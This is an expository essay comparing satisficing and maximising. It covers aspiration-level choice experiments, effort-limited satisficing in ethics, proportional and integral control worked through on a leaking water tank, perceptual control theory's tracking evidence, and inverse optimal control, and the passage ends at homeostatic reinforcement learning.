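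But the researcher has to explain how the person came to have such a good rule, for example through evolution, learning or advice from others. The researcher also needs an independent measure of the cost of thinking, which some experiments provide. Oprea (2020), whose work Giarlotta and Petralia describe, had people carry out a series of rules and then measured how much they would pay to avoid the complex ones. How complex a rule felt also depended on how the experimenter presented it and on what the person had done before, so researchers can't assign each rule a single cost for everyone.

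Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Case-Based Optimization* (1996) showed how a satisficer could learn to choose the best option. Their agent faces the same choice repeatedly and adjusts its aspiration level as it goes. The adjustments have to be realistic, so that the aspiration level moves toward the best average result so far, and ambitious, so that the agent does not settle before it has tried every option enough times. In the long run, such an agent chooses the option with the highest expected pay-off almost all the time.

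Suppose one slot machine pays 5 on average and another pays 6. A player who is happy with 4 may try the machine that pays 5 and stay there permanently. If she starts out hoping for 10, both machines disappoint her, so she keeps switching between them and learns what each one pays. Her aspiration level then falls toward 6, until only the better machine is good enough. This result requires a great many repetitions of the same problem, so it has little bearing on people who sell two or three houses in their lives.

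### When choices alone cannot settle it

Even for a single agent, a list of its choices may not reveal which rule it used. Suppose a tenant values flats A, B, C and D at 30, 60, 40 and 90, with an aspiration level of 50. She always looks at them in alphabetical order and takes the first that is good enough. If none is, she takes the last one. With all four on the market, she takes B. If B is gone, she takes D, and if D is gone too, she takes C. She takes A only when there is nothing else.

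Someone who maximises the ranking B, D, C, A would make the same choices. A ranking also fits the choices of any satisficer who always searches in the same order, because she chooses earlier satisfactory options over later ones, and any satisfactory option over any unsatisfactory one. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant (2006) discussed satisficing and other such procedures in *A Model of Choice from Lists*. An observer who saw only what the tenant chose from each set of flats would find no inconsistency, and could call her a maximiser in the weak sense.

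The ranking does not match how much she values the flats, though, because it puts B above D, which she values 50% more. If she searched the flats in reverse order, she would take D whenever it was available, and the observer would have to conclude that her tastes had changed. To tell a satisficer from a maximiser, an observer therefore has to vary the order of search or see it. Giarlotta and Petralia report that Papi (2012) developed separate models of satisficing for cases in which the observer sees the whole sequence of options, only the first set of options, or none of the sequence.

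*Search and Satisficing* (Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin, 2011) describes an experiment designed to observe the search itself. Each option was a sum written out in words, worth its total in dollars. Participants chose from 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven additions and subtractions in each. They could change their selection as often as they liked within a round. The computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment in the round, so it made sense to select the best sum they had found so far.

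Participants found the best option in most of the easy rounds but in fewer than half of the hardest. Most behaved as Simon described, switching to larger sums as they found them and stopping once a sum reached a certain level. That level was lower when the sums were more complicated, which agrees with the search-cost account because harder sums take more effort to check. But the level was higher when there were more options, which the simple version of the account does not predict. The equation for z depends only on the distribution of values and the cost of one more look, and neither changes when the number of options rises from 20 to 40.

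The participants were therefore satisficers whose aspiration levels responded to costs, but not quite as optimal search requires. Caplin and colleagues inferred these levels from when people stopped, rather than asking them beforehand what they would accept. A person who stops after a few sums because she is tired might look as if she had reached her aspiration level, at least in a single round.

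For *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Elena Reutskaja, Rosemarie Nagel, Colin Camerer and colleagues gave people three seconds to choose a snack from 4, 9 or 16 on a screen and used eye-tracking to record which ones they looked at. People chose fairly well among the snacks they had looked at, although a snack's position affected whether they looked at it. A mixed model fitted better than either pure satisficing or a model in which people look at as many snacks as they can and take the best. In the mixed model, people become more likely to stop as time passes and as the best snack they have seen gets better. The effect of time may be weaker when people have longer to choose.

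Aguiar and colleagues (2023) ran a more recent test, a large online experiment that Giarlotta and Petralia also review. The results did not fit the random utility model, in which every choice maximises some ranking but the rankings vary across the population. They were compatible with models in which people pay attention to only some of the options. This is evidence against one common form of maximising, but it doesn't support Simon's rule in particular, because a person who overlooks half the options may still pick the best of the rest.

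### Turning down a better option

Philosophers have mostly asked whether it can ever be rational to take less than the best. Michael Slote thought it could, and gave the example of a woman who puts her house on the market at a price she considers good enough, although she could get more without any extra delay or uncertainty. Critics, including Philip Pettit and Michael Byron, have replied with versions of a dilemma. If she has some reason not to ask for more, such as wanting to avoid trouble, she is maximising once we count that reason, and otherwise she is turning down money for no reason.

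Thorstad sides with the critics about the house. He points out that if the seller doesn't want the money for herself, she could give it to charity. He suspects that the example seems plausible only because it is hard to imagine a higher price that wouldn't delay the sale, put off a buyer or attract greedy relatives. In any case, the example is an odd one for a defender of Simon to rely on, since Simon's seller doesn't know whether anybody will offer more.

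Thorstad still thinks that satisficing can be a rational way to decide. In his example, a person books the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, and has three stars and breakfast. She may pass over an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a barely adequate one for $149. Thorstad thinks the booking was irrational because a better one was available, but the method may have been rational because comparing every hotel would have taken too long. We assess the booking by the quality of the room, and the method by how well it generally does given the time it takes.

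Simon later held that behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, which would make the $149 booking rational too. Thorstad objects with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may be a sensible policy, because checking every one would waste effort, but we still want to call this answer a mistake. Distinguishing the policy from the answer also lets us call a satisficer's method good without defending every choice she makes with it.

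The dilemma has an exception when there is no best option. Suppose someone can have any number of happy days she names, and naming a larger number has no downside. Whatever number she names, she could have named a larger one, so a rule that she must choose the best would condemn every choice. Many philosophers think she can rationally pick a very large number and stop there. She isn't saving on search costs, since she already knows all her options, and it seems harsh to call her irrational for failing to do something impossible. But few real choices are like this, and choices about house prices certainly aren't.

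### Capping effort instead of results

Satisficing has also attracted moral philosophers who judge actions by their consequences but do not want to require everyone to do the most good possible all the time. Slote's version, the simplest, permits any act whose consequences are good enough. In Tim Mulgan's counterexample, a bystander can stop a runaway trolley with ten people on board by using a heavy sandbag, or by shooting a man called Bob so that he falls on the track. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one. If 90% of the best result is good enough, the bystander may shoot him, even though the sandbag would save the ten without killing anyone.

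Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* avoids this by setting the limit on effort rather than on results. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as anything else the agent could do with up to X units of willpower, or with as much willpower as the act itself takes, whichever is greater. Suppose X is 5, and an agent can do nothing, use 4 units of willpower to do 20 units of good, or use 8 units of willpower to do either 30 or 50 units of good. She may do 20, because that is the most good she can do within the limit, or she may exceed the limit and do 50. Doing nothing is impermissible because she could do 20 within the limit, and doing 30 is impermissible because the same effort would do 50.

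Chappell's view reverses the rule of the minimal-effort satisficer. It limits the agent's effort and then requires the best result within that limit, so the agent is still a maximiser, but a constrained one.

Chappell means mental effort, which he distinguishes from what an act costs the agent. He imagines a person who could donate a large part of her savings to effective charities, which she has never considered doing. He then imagines that she has set up the same donation while sleepwalking, has got used to the idea in her dreams, and only has to leave it in place. The money is the same in both cases, but giving it is much harder in the first. Similarly, a lazy person may find it hard to get to the gym even if she knows that she will enjoy it and be better off. These cases suggest that difficulty and cost are different, but they do not show that cost is irrelevant, and Chappell allows that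 a theory could give weight to both.

His view is compatible with maximising in one sense, since he thinks an agent always has most reason to do what is best. The limit on effort determines only what she can do without deserving blame. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell argues more generally that maximising views, satisficing views and the view that acts are only better or worse than one another need not conflict. If so, the dilemma about the house seller is less of a threat to satisficing in ethics, because an act can be permissible even if the agent had reason to do better.

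But the limit on effort creates its own problem. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, returns to the trolley and supposes that shooting Bob is slightly easier than pushing the sandbag, and that the situation doesn't require any effort from the bystander. He may then do nothing, but he may also shoot Bob, since nothing else that takes so little effort would do more good. In Slater's general recipe for such cases, 5 units of effort produce 10 units of good and slightly more effort would produce 10,000.

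Chappell anticipated part of this. He wanted the limit to depend on the circumstances, so that nobody would be permitted to do just a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. That would deal with the 10 and the 10,000, but it is less clear that it would protect Bob, because shooting him saves nine lives on balance and moving the sandbag saves ten, only one more. Chappell also raises the limit for people who show too little moral concern, and a man who shoots a bystander to save himself the effort of moving a sandbag surely does. Slater considers ways of amending views like Chappell's and argues that they either still permit such acts or become too demanding again. Chappell can rule out the shooting by appealing to moral concern, but then the judgement about concern decides the case, and the limit on effort is merely adjusted to fit it.

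## How a proportional controller behaves

Chappell's agent starts with a fixed limit on effort and does as much good as it can within that limit. A proportional controller has no such limit in its formula, and sets its effort afresh at each reading according to the size of the error. Suppose the level of water in a tank is 12 cm and an agent has the job of bringing it to 20 cm. Once a minute the agent reads the level, x, and adds enough water to raise it by u cm, while a leak lowers it by d cm. The level a minute later is

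x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) − d, where u = k(r − x).

Unlike the heated room in the first section, the tank keeps the water from earlier minutes, so the agent's efforts accumulate.

Let the reference value, r, be 20 and the gain, k, be 0.5, so that each minute the agent adds half of what is missing. If the tank does not leak, the error in successive minutes is 8, 4, 2, 1 and the effort is 4, 2, 1, 0.5. The level approaches 20 but never reaches it.

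If the tank also leaks 1 cm a minute, the level goes from 12 to 15, 16.5 and 17.25, and eventually settles at 18. At 18 the error is 2, so the agent adds 1 cm of water a minute, exactly as much as leaks out. The agent cannot hold the level at 20 with this rule, because at 20 the error would be zero and the agent would add nothing. In general, the level stops changing when the water added, k(r − x), equals the leak, d, so the steady offset is d/k, here 1/0.5 = 2.

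The heated room has the same defect in a worse form. With a gain of 0.5 it settles at 13 degrees, 7 short of the reference value, because an error of 7 produces 3.5 units of power, which is just enough to keep the room at 13. Engineers describe such cases by the loop gain, which is the correction that one unit of error produces around the whole loop. In the room, one degree of error produces half a unit of power, which produces one degree of warmth, so the loop gain is 1. A loop gain of L reduces a constant disturbance to 1/(1 + L) of its size. Without heating the room would be 14 degrees too cold. A loop gain of 1 reduces this to 7 degrees, and a loop gain of 30 would reduce it to less than half a degree.

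### Three agents and one leak

A maximiser of the water level and a minimal-effort satisficer with an aspiration level of 20 cm each control the same leaking tank, and no agent can add more than 4 cm a minute. The satisficer has to reach 20 cm and stay there, and it knows the size of the leak. Each cell below gives the level in centimetres, with the effort for the next minute in brackets.

| Minute | Maximiser | Minimal-effort satisficer | Proportional controller |
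|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 (4) | 12 (4) | 12 (4) |
| 1 | 15 (4) | 15 (4) | 15 (2.5) |
| 2 | 18 (4) | 18 (3) | 16.5 (1.75) |
| 3 | 21 (4) | 20 (1) | 17.25 (1.38) |
| 4 | 24 (4) | 20 (1) | 17.63 (1.19) |
| Long run | rises by 3 a minute (4) | 20 (1) | 18 (1) |

The satisficer raises the level quickly because that uses less water. It has to raise the level by 8 cm and also replace 1 cm for every minute it takes, so the three-minute route uses 11 cm of water and a four-minute route would use 12. The maximiser never stops because its objective counts only the level. If its objective also penalised effort, it would stop at some point, and with a suitable penalty it would behave exactly like the proportional controller.

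An observer who saw only the first minute could not tell the three apart. In the long run the satisficer and the controller make the same effort, but the satisficer reaches 20 cm and the controller only 18 cm. Raising the controller's reference value to 22 cm would make it settle at 20 cm, but choosing that value requires knowing the size of the leak, and it would be wrong as soon as the leak changed.

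Suppose the leak increases to 2 cm a minute after the controller and the satisficer have both settled. The controller settles again at 16 cm, adding 2 cm a minute. A satisficer that notices the change also adds 2 cm a minute and stays at 20 cm. One that doesn't notice keeps adding 1 cm a minute, and its tank is empty after 20 minutes. The controller is therefore less accurate than a satisficer that notices the change, but safer than one that doesn't.

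### Too much gain

Since the offset is d/k, a higher gain makes it smaller. With a gain of 1 the tank settles at 19 instead of 18. But there is a limit to how far this can go. Leave out the leak and the cap for a moment, and let the agent remove water as well as add it. Each minute multiplies the error by 1 − k, with these results:

| Gain | Error, minute by minute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
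| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |

With a gain between 1 and 2, the level overshoots the target with each correction, but by less each time. With a gain of exactly 2, it swings between 12 and 28 cm forever. With a gain above 2, each correction is still in the right direction but is so large that it leaves a bigger error than the one before.

The overshoot comes from acting once a minute on a single reading. An agent that corrected this tank continuously and without delay would not overshoot, however high its gain. The same problem occurs in a shower where the hot water takes a few seconds to arrive. People turn the tap further because the water is still cold, and it then becomes too hot.

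Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, derived the same pattern for loops in general. In his model, the output moves only a fraction of the way towards its newly calculated value at each step. One fraction brings the loop to rest in a single step, and twice that fraction makes it oscillate endlessly. For a loop gain of 30, these fractions are 1/31 and 2/31, or about 3% and 6%, so a loop with high gain has to adjust its output gradually.

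### Removing the offset

Engineers remove the steady offset with integral action, which adds a second term to the effort in proportion to the sum of past errors. Suppose the agent adds 0.5 times the present error plus 0.05 times the sum of all earlier ones. With the leak at 1 cm a minute, the level at one-minute intervals is now 12, 15, 16.9, 18.1 and 18.9. After eight minutes it is within a tenth of a centimetre of 20. It then rises above 20 by less than half a millimetre before settling at 20.

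This works because the sum keeps growing as long as the level is below 20, and the effort grows with it. The sum can stop changing only when the error is zero. By then the sum has reached 20, and 0.05 × 20 is 1, the size of the leak, so the controller has in effect stored that size without measuring it.

Once settled, a controller with integral action does the same as the minimal-effort satisficer, adding 1 cm of water a minute to hold the level at 20 cm. It gets there several minutes later, but by the time both have settled they have used the same amount of water, since all of it either raised the level or leaked away. They still differ when the level is above 20 cm, as they did in the sun-warmed room, because only the controller bails water out if somebody tips in a bucketful.

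### When effort runs out

Every real agent has a maximum effort. With a cap of 4 cm a minute and a gain of 0.5, the agent reaches its maximum at an error of 8 cm, and a larger error doesn't increase its effort. If the tank were empty, the error would be 20 cm and the formula would give 10 cm a minute, but the agent would still add only 4.

In the 2015 discussion, a reader worried that an agent with a bounded value function might regard a world with 10¹⁸ tortured people as just as bad as one with any larger number. Vaniver replied that a capped controller would also treat them alike, because both would call for its greatest effort. He added that the bound would then come from what the agent can do rather than how much it can care, though he was not sure this made much difference.

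The cap can also make a controller look like a maximiser. If the reference value is 1,000 cm and the tank is tall enough, the controller adds 4 cm a minute until the level reaches 992 cm. For more than five hours, nobody could distinguish it from the maximiser in the table. A system of negative feedback loops can therefore work at its maximum rate without competition or any other outside pressure if its reference value is far out of reach. How the value came to be so high would still need explaining.

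In a debate between Hans Blom and Powers in Closed Loop (1993), the quarterly of a group of control theorists, one contribution argued that stabilising control is incompatible with top performance. In the high jump, only the greatest height matters, not the path to it. A rocket to Mars runs at full power all the way, and the only decision is when to turn round and start braking. The capped controller is a partial answer to this, since it can also run at full power, but it can't decide when to turn round. If it sensed only the distance to Mars, it would keep accelerating until it was nearly there and arrive much too fast.

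### Perceptual control theory

Powers thought that organisms are made of loops like these. Engineering diagrams show the reference value as an input from outside because the system's user sets it. Powers argued that psychologists reading these diagrams had mistaken the reference value for a stimulus. He held that a living thing's reference values come from within and that nobody outside can set them directly. An experimenter can ask a person to keep a spot of light in the middle of a screen, but the person may choose to keep it an inch higher.

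The loops form a hierarchy, which *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory in tracking* (2020) describes as a cascade in both directions. Perceptions go up, becoming more complex at each level, while reference values go down, because each loop's output sets the reference values of the loops below it. Only the lowest loops move muscles. According to the theory, if errors persist, a process called reorganisation changes the loops by trial and error until control returns.

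In Powers's theory, the hierarchy of control loops explains how we can raise an arm even though the body has loops that hold a limb in place and resist anything that displaces it. A higher loop changes the reference value for the arm's position, which changes the reference values for joint angles, muscle length and muscle tension. The loops that held the arm down then raise it and resist any knocks on the way, so the brain does not have to switch them off first.

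In this theory, conflict occurs when two control loops push one variable towards different values. Suppose a tank without a leak has two controllers, both with a gain of 0.5, one with a reference value of 20 cm and the other with a reference value of 10 cm. The level settles at 15 cm. One controller adds 2.5 cm every minute, the other removes 2.5 cm, and neither eliminates its error. If both raise their gain to 0.9, the level stays at 15 cm, but each now moves 4.5 cm a minute. Integral action makes the conflict worse, because both errors persist and both efforts climb until they reach a cap. A man who wants to be noticed at a meeting but also wants to avoid embarrassing himself may be in this position, and may be exhausted after an hour even though he said almost nothing.

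The theory also predicts how fast an animal will press a lever for food. Powers supposed that the animal controls the rate at which it gets food. Let n be the number of presses needed for each pellet, q the animal's reference value in pellets a minute, and s the number of free pellets that arrive each minute. The animal should then press n(q − s) times a minute. If q is 2 and there is no free food, it should press 20 times a minute when a pellet takes 10 presses, and 40 times when a pellet takes 20. If a pellet takes 10 presses and the animal gets half a pellet a minute free, it should slow to 15 presses a minute. With 2 free pellets a minute, it should stop.

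Powers thought that these predictions agreed with what experimenters had seen, although he excluded schedules so demanding that the effort itself disturbs the animal. The predictions are informative because the animal should press more when each press earns less food, whereas it might have pressed more when each press earned more. But a satisficer whose aspiration level was 2 pellets a minute would press at the same rates, so lever-pressing cannot distinguish it from a controller with a high loop gain.

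### The tracking experiments

Most of the direct evidence comes from a simple computer task. In the first of Powers's six experiments, a practised participant moved a handle to keep a short bar of light level with a row of dots on a screen. The bar's position was the sum of the handle's position and a smoothed random disturbance generated by the computer. The participant could detect the disturbance only through its effect on the bar. A run usually lasted a minute.

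Participants kept the bar within about 2% of full scale of its target position. Their handle movements nearly mirrored the invisible disturbance, with a correlation normally above .99. The correlation between the bar and the handle was normally below .1, even though seeing the bar was participants' only way of knowing what to do. An experimenter looking for a stimulus that correlated with the response would have wrongly rejected the bar. Powers estimated the loop gain at 30 or more, which would leave about 3% of a steady disturbance uncorrected.

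In another experiment he changed the link between handle and bar so that the same handle movement had up to three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as in the middle. Most participants didn't notice the change and did equally well. But a plot of their handle movements against the disturbance was now a curve, with the shape of the new link's inverse. Powers called this a behavioural illusion, because the curve looks like a property of the person but is a property of the equipment. The result also shows how an agent can behave as if it had worked out f, the function that turns effort into results, when it has only kept correcting errors.

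He also reversed the link over a small region in the middle of the screen, which turned negative feedback there into positive feedback. A few participants complained that the handle was broken. They skipped across the region as fast as they could to the nearest place where they could control the bar again, and outside the region they did as well as before.

In the last two experiments, one handle moved four bars, each with its own disturbance. The participant chose one of at least 16 things to hold steady, which could be a single bar or a relation between bars, such as two of them being level. To find out which one the participant had chosen, Powers compared how much each varied with how much it would have varied if the handle had moved independently of the disturbances. The controlled one varied far less than this. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the control, while covering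 the others had no effect. Powers called this procedure the test for the controlled quantity.

Richard Marken extended the method to a hierarchy of control loops. In *Perceptual organization of behavior* (1986), participants used two handles at once to keep the distances between two pairs of lines constant. A model with two levels of loops reproduced their movements with a correlation of about .99, even when he changed how the handles affected the lines. In *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior* (1991), people controlled a cursor in two dimensions, and Marken produced movements that looked like pre-planned coordination just by choosing the disturbances.

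These correlations are very high for psychology, but they are less impressive than they look, because anyone who keeps the bar still must move the handle opposite to the disturbance, whatever mental process she uses. A model that does the task well will therefore resemble a person who does it well. Powers himself wanted readers to see that an ideal controller could produce no other result. The correlations establish that people control what they see in this task, but they are much weaker evidence of which rule people use.

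In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) tested the model by having 20 adults follow a moving target with a joystick for 45 one-minute runs each. They fitted four numbers to each person's first 15 runs: a gain, a delay, a reference value and a damping constant, which makes the output gradually die away. They then used these numbers to predict the person's cursor position on new runs with new targets. The predictions missed by 2.05% of the target's range on the same day and 1.82% a week or more later.

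But the experimenters had chosen a difficulty at which each person could stay within 3% of the target, so copying the target's path would have predicted the cursor to within roughly 3%. Models fitted to other people missed by 2.11%, compared with 1.91% for a person's own model, a statistically significant but small difference. The fitted numbers, especially the gain, varied clearly between people and stayed stable within each person. Parker and colleagues also describe earlier work by Thomas Bourbon, whose models still correlated at .98 with five people's movements after a year, and with his own after five years.

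*Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (2018) gives the fitted form of Powers's rule, in which the cursor's speed is proportional to its distance from the target, after a short delay. In u = k(r − x), u is therefore the speed of the cursor rather than the position of the hand. This matches the tank without a leak, where the level changes each minute in proportion to the error. A target that moves steadily away acts like a leak and leaves the cursor a constant distance behind.

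People do better than this when they can predict the target's movement. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, studied 28 people who followed either an irregular target or one that moved up and down in a regular wave. Their cursors lagged the irregular target by 221 milliseconds on average, but the regular one by only 54. Visual feedback takes at least about 100 milliseconds to affect the hand, so the participants must have been anticipating the regular target. For that target, the standard model fitted best with an impossibly short delay of under 2 milliseconds. A version that estimated the target's future position from its speed fitted better at delays above 170 milliseconds. For the irregular target, the extra term brought no clear advantage.

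So a controller that reacts only to the present error is a good model of tracking only when the target is unpredictable. People working within Powers's theory developed both the original model and the corrected version. *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory in tracking* found only 13 published studies that had fitted such a model to tracking data, with a total of 53 participants. It supported the main claim, that people act against disturbances to hold a perception at a reference value of their own, but none of the studies had modelled reorganisation, and they covered a narrow range of tasks.

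Researchers from other traditions explain the same kind of behaviour differently. People often correct in short bursts rather than continuously, and the 2018 paper on intermittent decisions treats steering a car in this way. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (2022) assumes that people balance accuracy against the effort of moving, which makes them maximisers. It reanalysed data from three people who had followed a blurred spot with a mouse. Its model estimated how uncertain they were about the spot's position, and these estimates were closer to the results of a separate test than those of a model that left out the effort of moving. Three people are very few, but the result shows that a maximising model can also handle tracking data, so a good fit alone does not show which kind of agent produced the data.

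### Whether the theory fits anything

Vaniver's concession that enough loops can implement any function is a more serious problem outside the laboratory. In another forum discussion, a critic asked what the reference value is when somebody looks for a mate, how the senses supply something to compare with it, and what the output is. A defender answered that the reference is having a mate, and that the person perceives he has none and takes whatever steps he thinks appropriate. The critic replied that this only relabels the problem, since all the difficulty is in recognising a suitable mate and knowing which steps to take.

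The defender thought the demand unreasonable. He said that anyone who could trace the search for a mate down to nerve impulses would know how to build a human-level artificial intelligence, and that Newton's mechanics gives no general solution for many bodies attracting one another either. But as the critic pointed out, we can use Newton's laws to calculate the paths of any particular set of bodies, step by step. We can't do a similar calculation for the search for a mate, because the theory specifies no perceived quantity, gain or units. Another participant replied that "seeking a mate" covers a huge range of behaviour that no theory explains fully. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the theory can explain such behaviour.

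The better defence is that the theory rules out some results once someone names the controlled variable. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists three predictions. First, a perception that a person controls should have no reliable statistical relationship with her actions. Second, disturbing perceptions in various ways should reveal which one she controls. Third, a model should match a particular individual's behaviour. The tracking experiments could have contradicted the first two predictions but did not. The third provides weaker support, given how well other people's models did.

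The second prediction could in principle apply to the search for company. Suppose Anna goes to three parties a week, and we think she does so to keep the amount of company she has at some reference value. If we are right, she should go to fewer parties after a talkative flatmate moves in, just as the animal presses less when free food arrives. If she is looking for a partner instead, the flatmate should make little difference.

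Before he ran the test, Powers could list the 16 things his participants might be controlling, but nobody can list everything Anna might be controlling. If she keeps going to parties, a defender of the theory can suggest that she controls her reputation for being fun, or her distance from the flatmate. Each suggestion is testable, but if the theory allows an unlimited number of them, its defender can always propose another.

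Another critic on the forum objected to a study in which a model with four adjustable parameters matched four data points, as almost any such model could. The tracking studies avoid this problem. Parker and colleagues fitted four parameters to about 3,600 cursor readings a minute, and tested the models on runs not used to fit them. The same critic was willing to believe in simple control loops for movement, but asked for an experiment that finds one in a mental task without an obvious physical component. None of the 13 studies in the 2020 review does this, because all of them had people track something by hand.

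## Whether proportional control restates maximising

Some of the tracking data also fitted a model in which people balance accuracy against the effort of moving, which is a form of maximising. This overlap is partly to be expected, because an agent that strikes this balance optimally can be a proportional controller.

### A cost that produces the rule

Take the tank without its leak. The error is e = r − x, the agent adds u cm of water, and a minute later the error is e − u. Suppose that the agent dislikes both error and effort, and acts so as to make the sum of

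q e² + w u²

over all future minutes as small as possible. The positive numbers q and w are the weights it puts on error and on effort. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, so this agent is a maximiser.

Call the lowest total cost it can achieve from an error of e by the name P e². (The total must have this form, because doubling the error and every later effort multiplies each cost by four.) It equals this minute's cost plus the lowest total cost from the next error, with u chosen to make the sum as small as possible:

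P e² = min over u of [q e² + w u² + P(e − u)²].

A little more effort costs 2wu per unit now and saves 2P(e − u) per unit later. At the best u these are equal, so

u = ke, where k = P/(w + P).

Substituting this into the equation for P e² gives P² − qP − qw = 0. If q is 1 and w is 2, then P is 2 and k is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. This is the gain of the controller in the previous section, so the maximiser does what that controller did. From an error of 8 cm, its total cost is 2 × 8² = 128. The total would be about 165 with a gain of 0.25 and 192 with a gain of 1.

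The rule is proportional because the penalties on error and effort are both squared. The penalty for one more centimetre of error grows in proportion to the error, and the penalty for one more centimetre of effort grows in proportion to the effort, so the two balance when effort is a fixed multiple of error. Other penalties lead to other rules. For example, if an agent that acts continuously minimises the absolute size of its error plus a multiple of its effort squared, its best effort rises with the square root of the error, so an error four times as large calls for only twice the effort.

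The engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out the general theory of such problems, which engineers call linear-quadratic because effects add linearly and costs are squares. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) note in *Kalman on dynamics and control* that economists remember him mainly for his filter, a method of estimating changing quantities that nobody can observe directly. But *Kalman 1960* ranks his work on linear-quadratic control, published the same year as the filter, as equally important.

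Simon also contributed to this theory. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* credits him (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) with a result about linear-quadratic problems in which the future is uncertain. Hansen and Sargent's *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* describes it as a two-step method. The agent first works out what it would do if it knew the future, then replaces the values it doesn't know with its best forecasts.

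Suppose rain and evaporation change the water level by a random amount each minute, averaging zero. The best forecast of each change is zero, so the agent should still add half the error. Larger random changes leave it worse off on average but do not alter its rule. The agent therefore maximises expected value without having to handle probabilities, one of the burdens Simon thought classical theory placed on people. However, this result depends on the squares. If the rim of the tank is at 21 cm and an overflow would ruin the floor, the agent should aim lower when the random changes are larger, even though they still average zero.

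### Gains that no such cost explains

The derivation also works backwards. A gain of k is best when

w/q = (1 − k)/k²,

so an observer who knows the gain can work out how much the agent minds effort. A gain of 0.5 implies that w/q is 2, a gain of 0.9 implies about 0.12, and a gain of 1 implies that effort costs nothing. No positive weights produce a gain above 1. An agent with such a gain pays to push the water past the target and then pays again to bring it back.

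But the tank is stable with any gain below 2, and this kind of cost does not explain all of those gains. For a gain of 1.5, the formula makes w/q equal to −2/9, which means effort would have to be a benefit to the agent in itself. The problem arises because the agent acts once a minute. For an agent that acts continuously, the best gain is √(q/w), which can be any positive number.

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which costs, if any, make a given control rule optimal. He called this the inverse problem and analysed it completely for linear systems with one control variable and fixed quadratic costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system with simple feedback of this kind is optimal for some quadratic cost, provided the cost can include the product of state and control, which in the tank is error times effort.

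For a gain of 1.5, one such cost is

4.5e² − 4eu + u².

With this cost P is 1, and the best effort is (2 + P)/(1 + P) = 1.5 times the error. (If we measured the error as x − r instead of r − x, the middle term would be +4eu.) The cost can also be written as (u − 2e)² + 0.5e². An agent that minimises it wants its effort to be twice its error, also wants the error to be small, and compromises at 1.5. This explanation of the high gain therefore assumes an even higher one in the agent's preferences. The product term would be more convincing if there were independent evidence for it, such as a pump that takes more work to run as the water rises, but nothing in the description of the tank suggests one.

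Kreindler and Jameson went further, showing that practically every linear controller is optimal for some cost function if the cost can also depend on how fast the effort changes. This includes controllers with memory, such as those with integral action. With this much freedom in choosing the cost, we can't predict anything about what a linear controller will do from the fact that it is a maximiser, as with weak maximising in general.

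Engineers use this freedom deliberately. *On cost design in applications of optimal control* (2021) first finds a stabilising rule and then constructs a cost that makes it optimal. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) does this for a family of rules that steer a unicycle to a target. Each rule minimises its own cost, which is zero when the unicycle is at rest at the target and positive otherwise. The costs also put an infinite penalty on forward speed at the target position. Choosing a cost this way is reasonable for an engineer, who wants a vehicle that works, but a psychologist who did the same would only be redescribing the behaviour she set out to explain.

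The claim that a controller is a maximiser becomes testable again if we restrict the allowed cost functions beforehand. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) excludes product terms and gives an exact condition for a suitable cost function to exist. Where none exists, one can only find the closest fit. *Designing MPC controllers by reverse-engineering existing LTI controllers* (2011), which treats discrete-time systems, likewise finds that a cost function without product terms is not guaranteed to match an arbitrary set of gains.

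### A leak the agent knows about

Even gains below 1 stop being optimal once there is a steady load. Suppose the tank leaks 1 cm a minute and the maximiser knows it. In the long run it has to add 1 cm a minute at any level it holds, so it might as well hold the level at 20 cm, where the error costs nothing. Its best rule is u = d + ke, where d is the leak. This leaves no offset, whereas a bare proportional controller always settles d/k below its reference value. With a known constant load, a bare proportional controller is therefore not optimal at any gain. (If the maximiser cares 1% less about each successive minute, it settles about 0.02 cm below 20, because it gains slightly by putting off effort.)

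The optimal rule can still be written as a proportional rule, since adding 1 + 0.5(20 − x) is the same as adding 0.5(22 − x). But 22 is the raised reference value from the previous section, and setting it requires knowing the leak.

One could also say that the bare controller has a different aim, but that aim would have to change whenever the leak does. Its effort of 0.5(20 − x) equals 1 + 0.5(18 − x), which is optimal for an agent that wants the water at 18 cm. If the leak grows to 2 cm a minute, the same effort equals 2 + 0.5(16 − x), which is optimal for an agent that wants 16 cm. The alternative is to say that the controller always wants 20 cm but believes that the leak averages zero, and never revises this belief even though the level is too low every minute.

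A maximiser that did not know about the leak would soon discover it, since it knows how much water it added and can see how far the level rose. It should then, by Simon's and Theil's result, act as if its estimate of the leak were correct. A controller with integral action also ends up storing the size of the leak, so it is closer to this maximiser than a purely proportional controller is.

### Deriving reward from set points

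Other researchers have started from the reference value and derived the reward from it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, began with the body's set points, which are reference values for quantities such as temperature and blood sugar. They combined these with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reinforcement learning methods normally take the reward as given, but they defined it as the amount by which an action reduces the animal's "drive", the distance between its internal state and the set point. Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal but unpleasant to one that has eaten too much.

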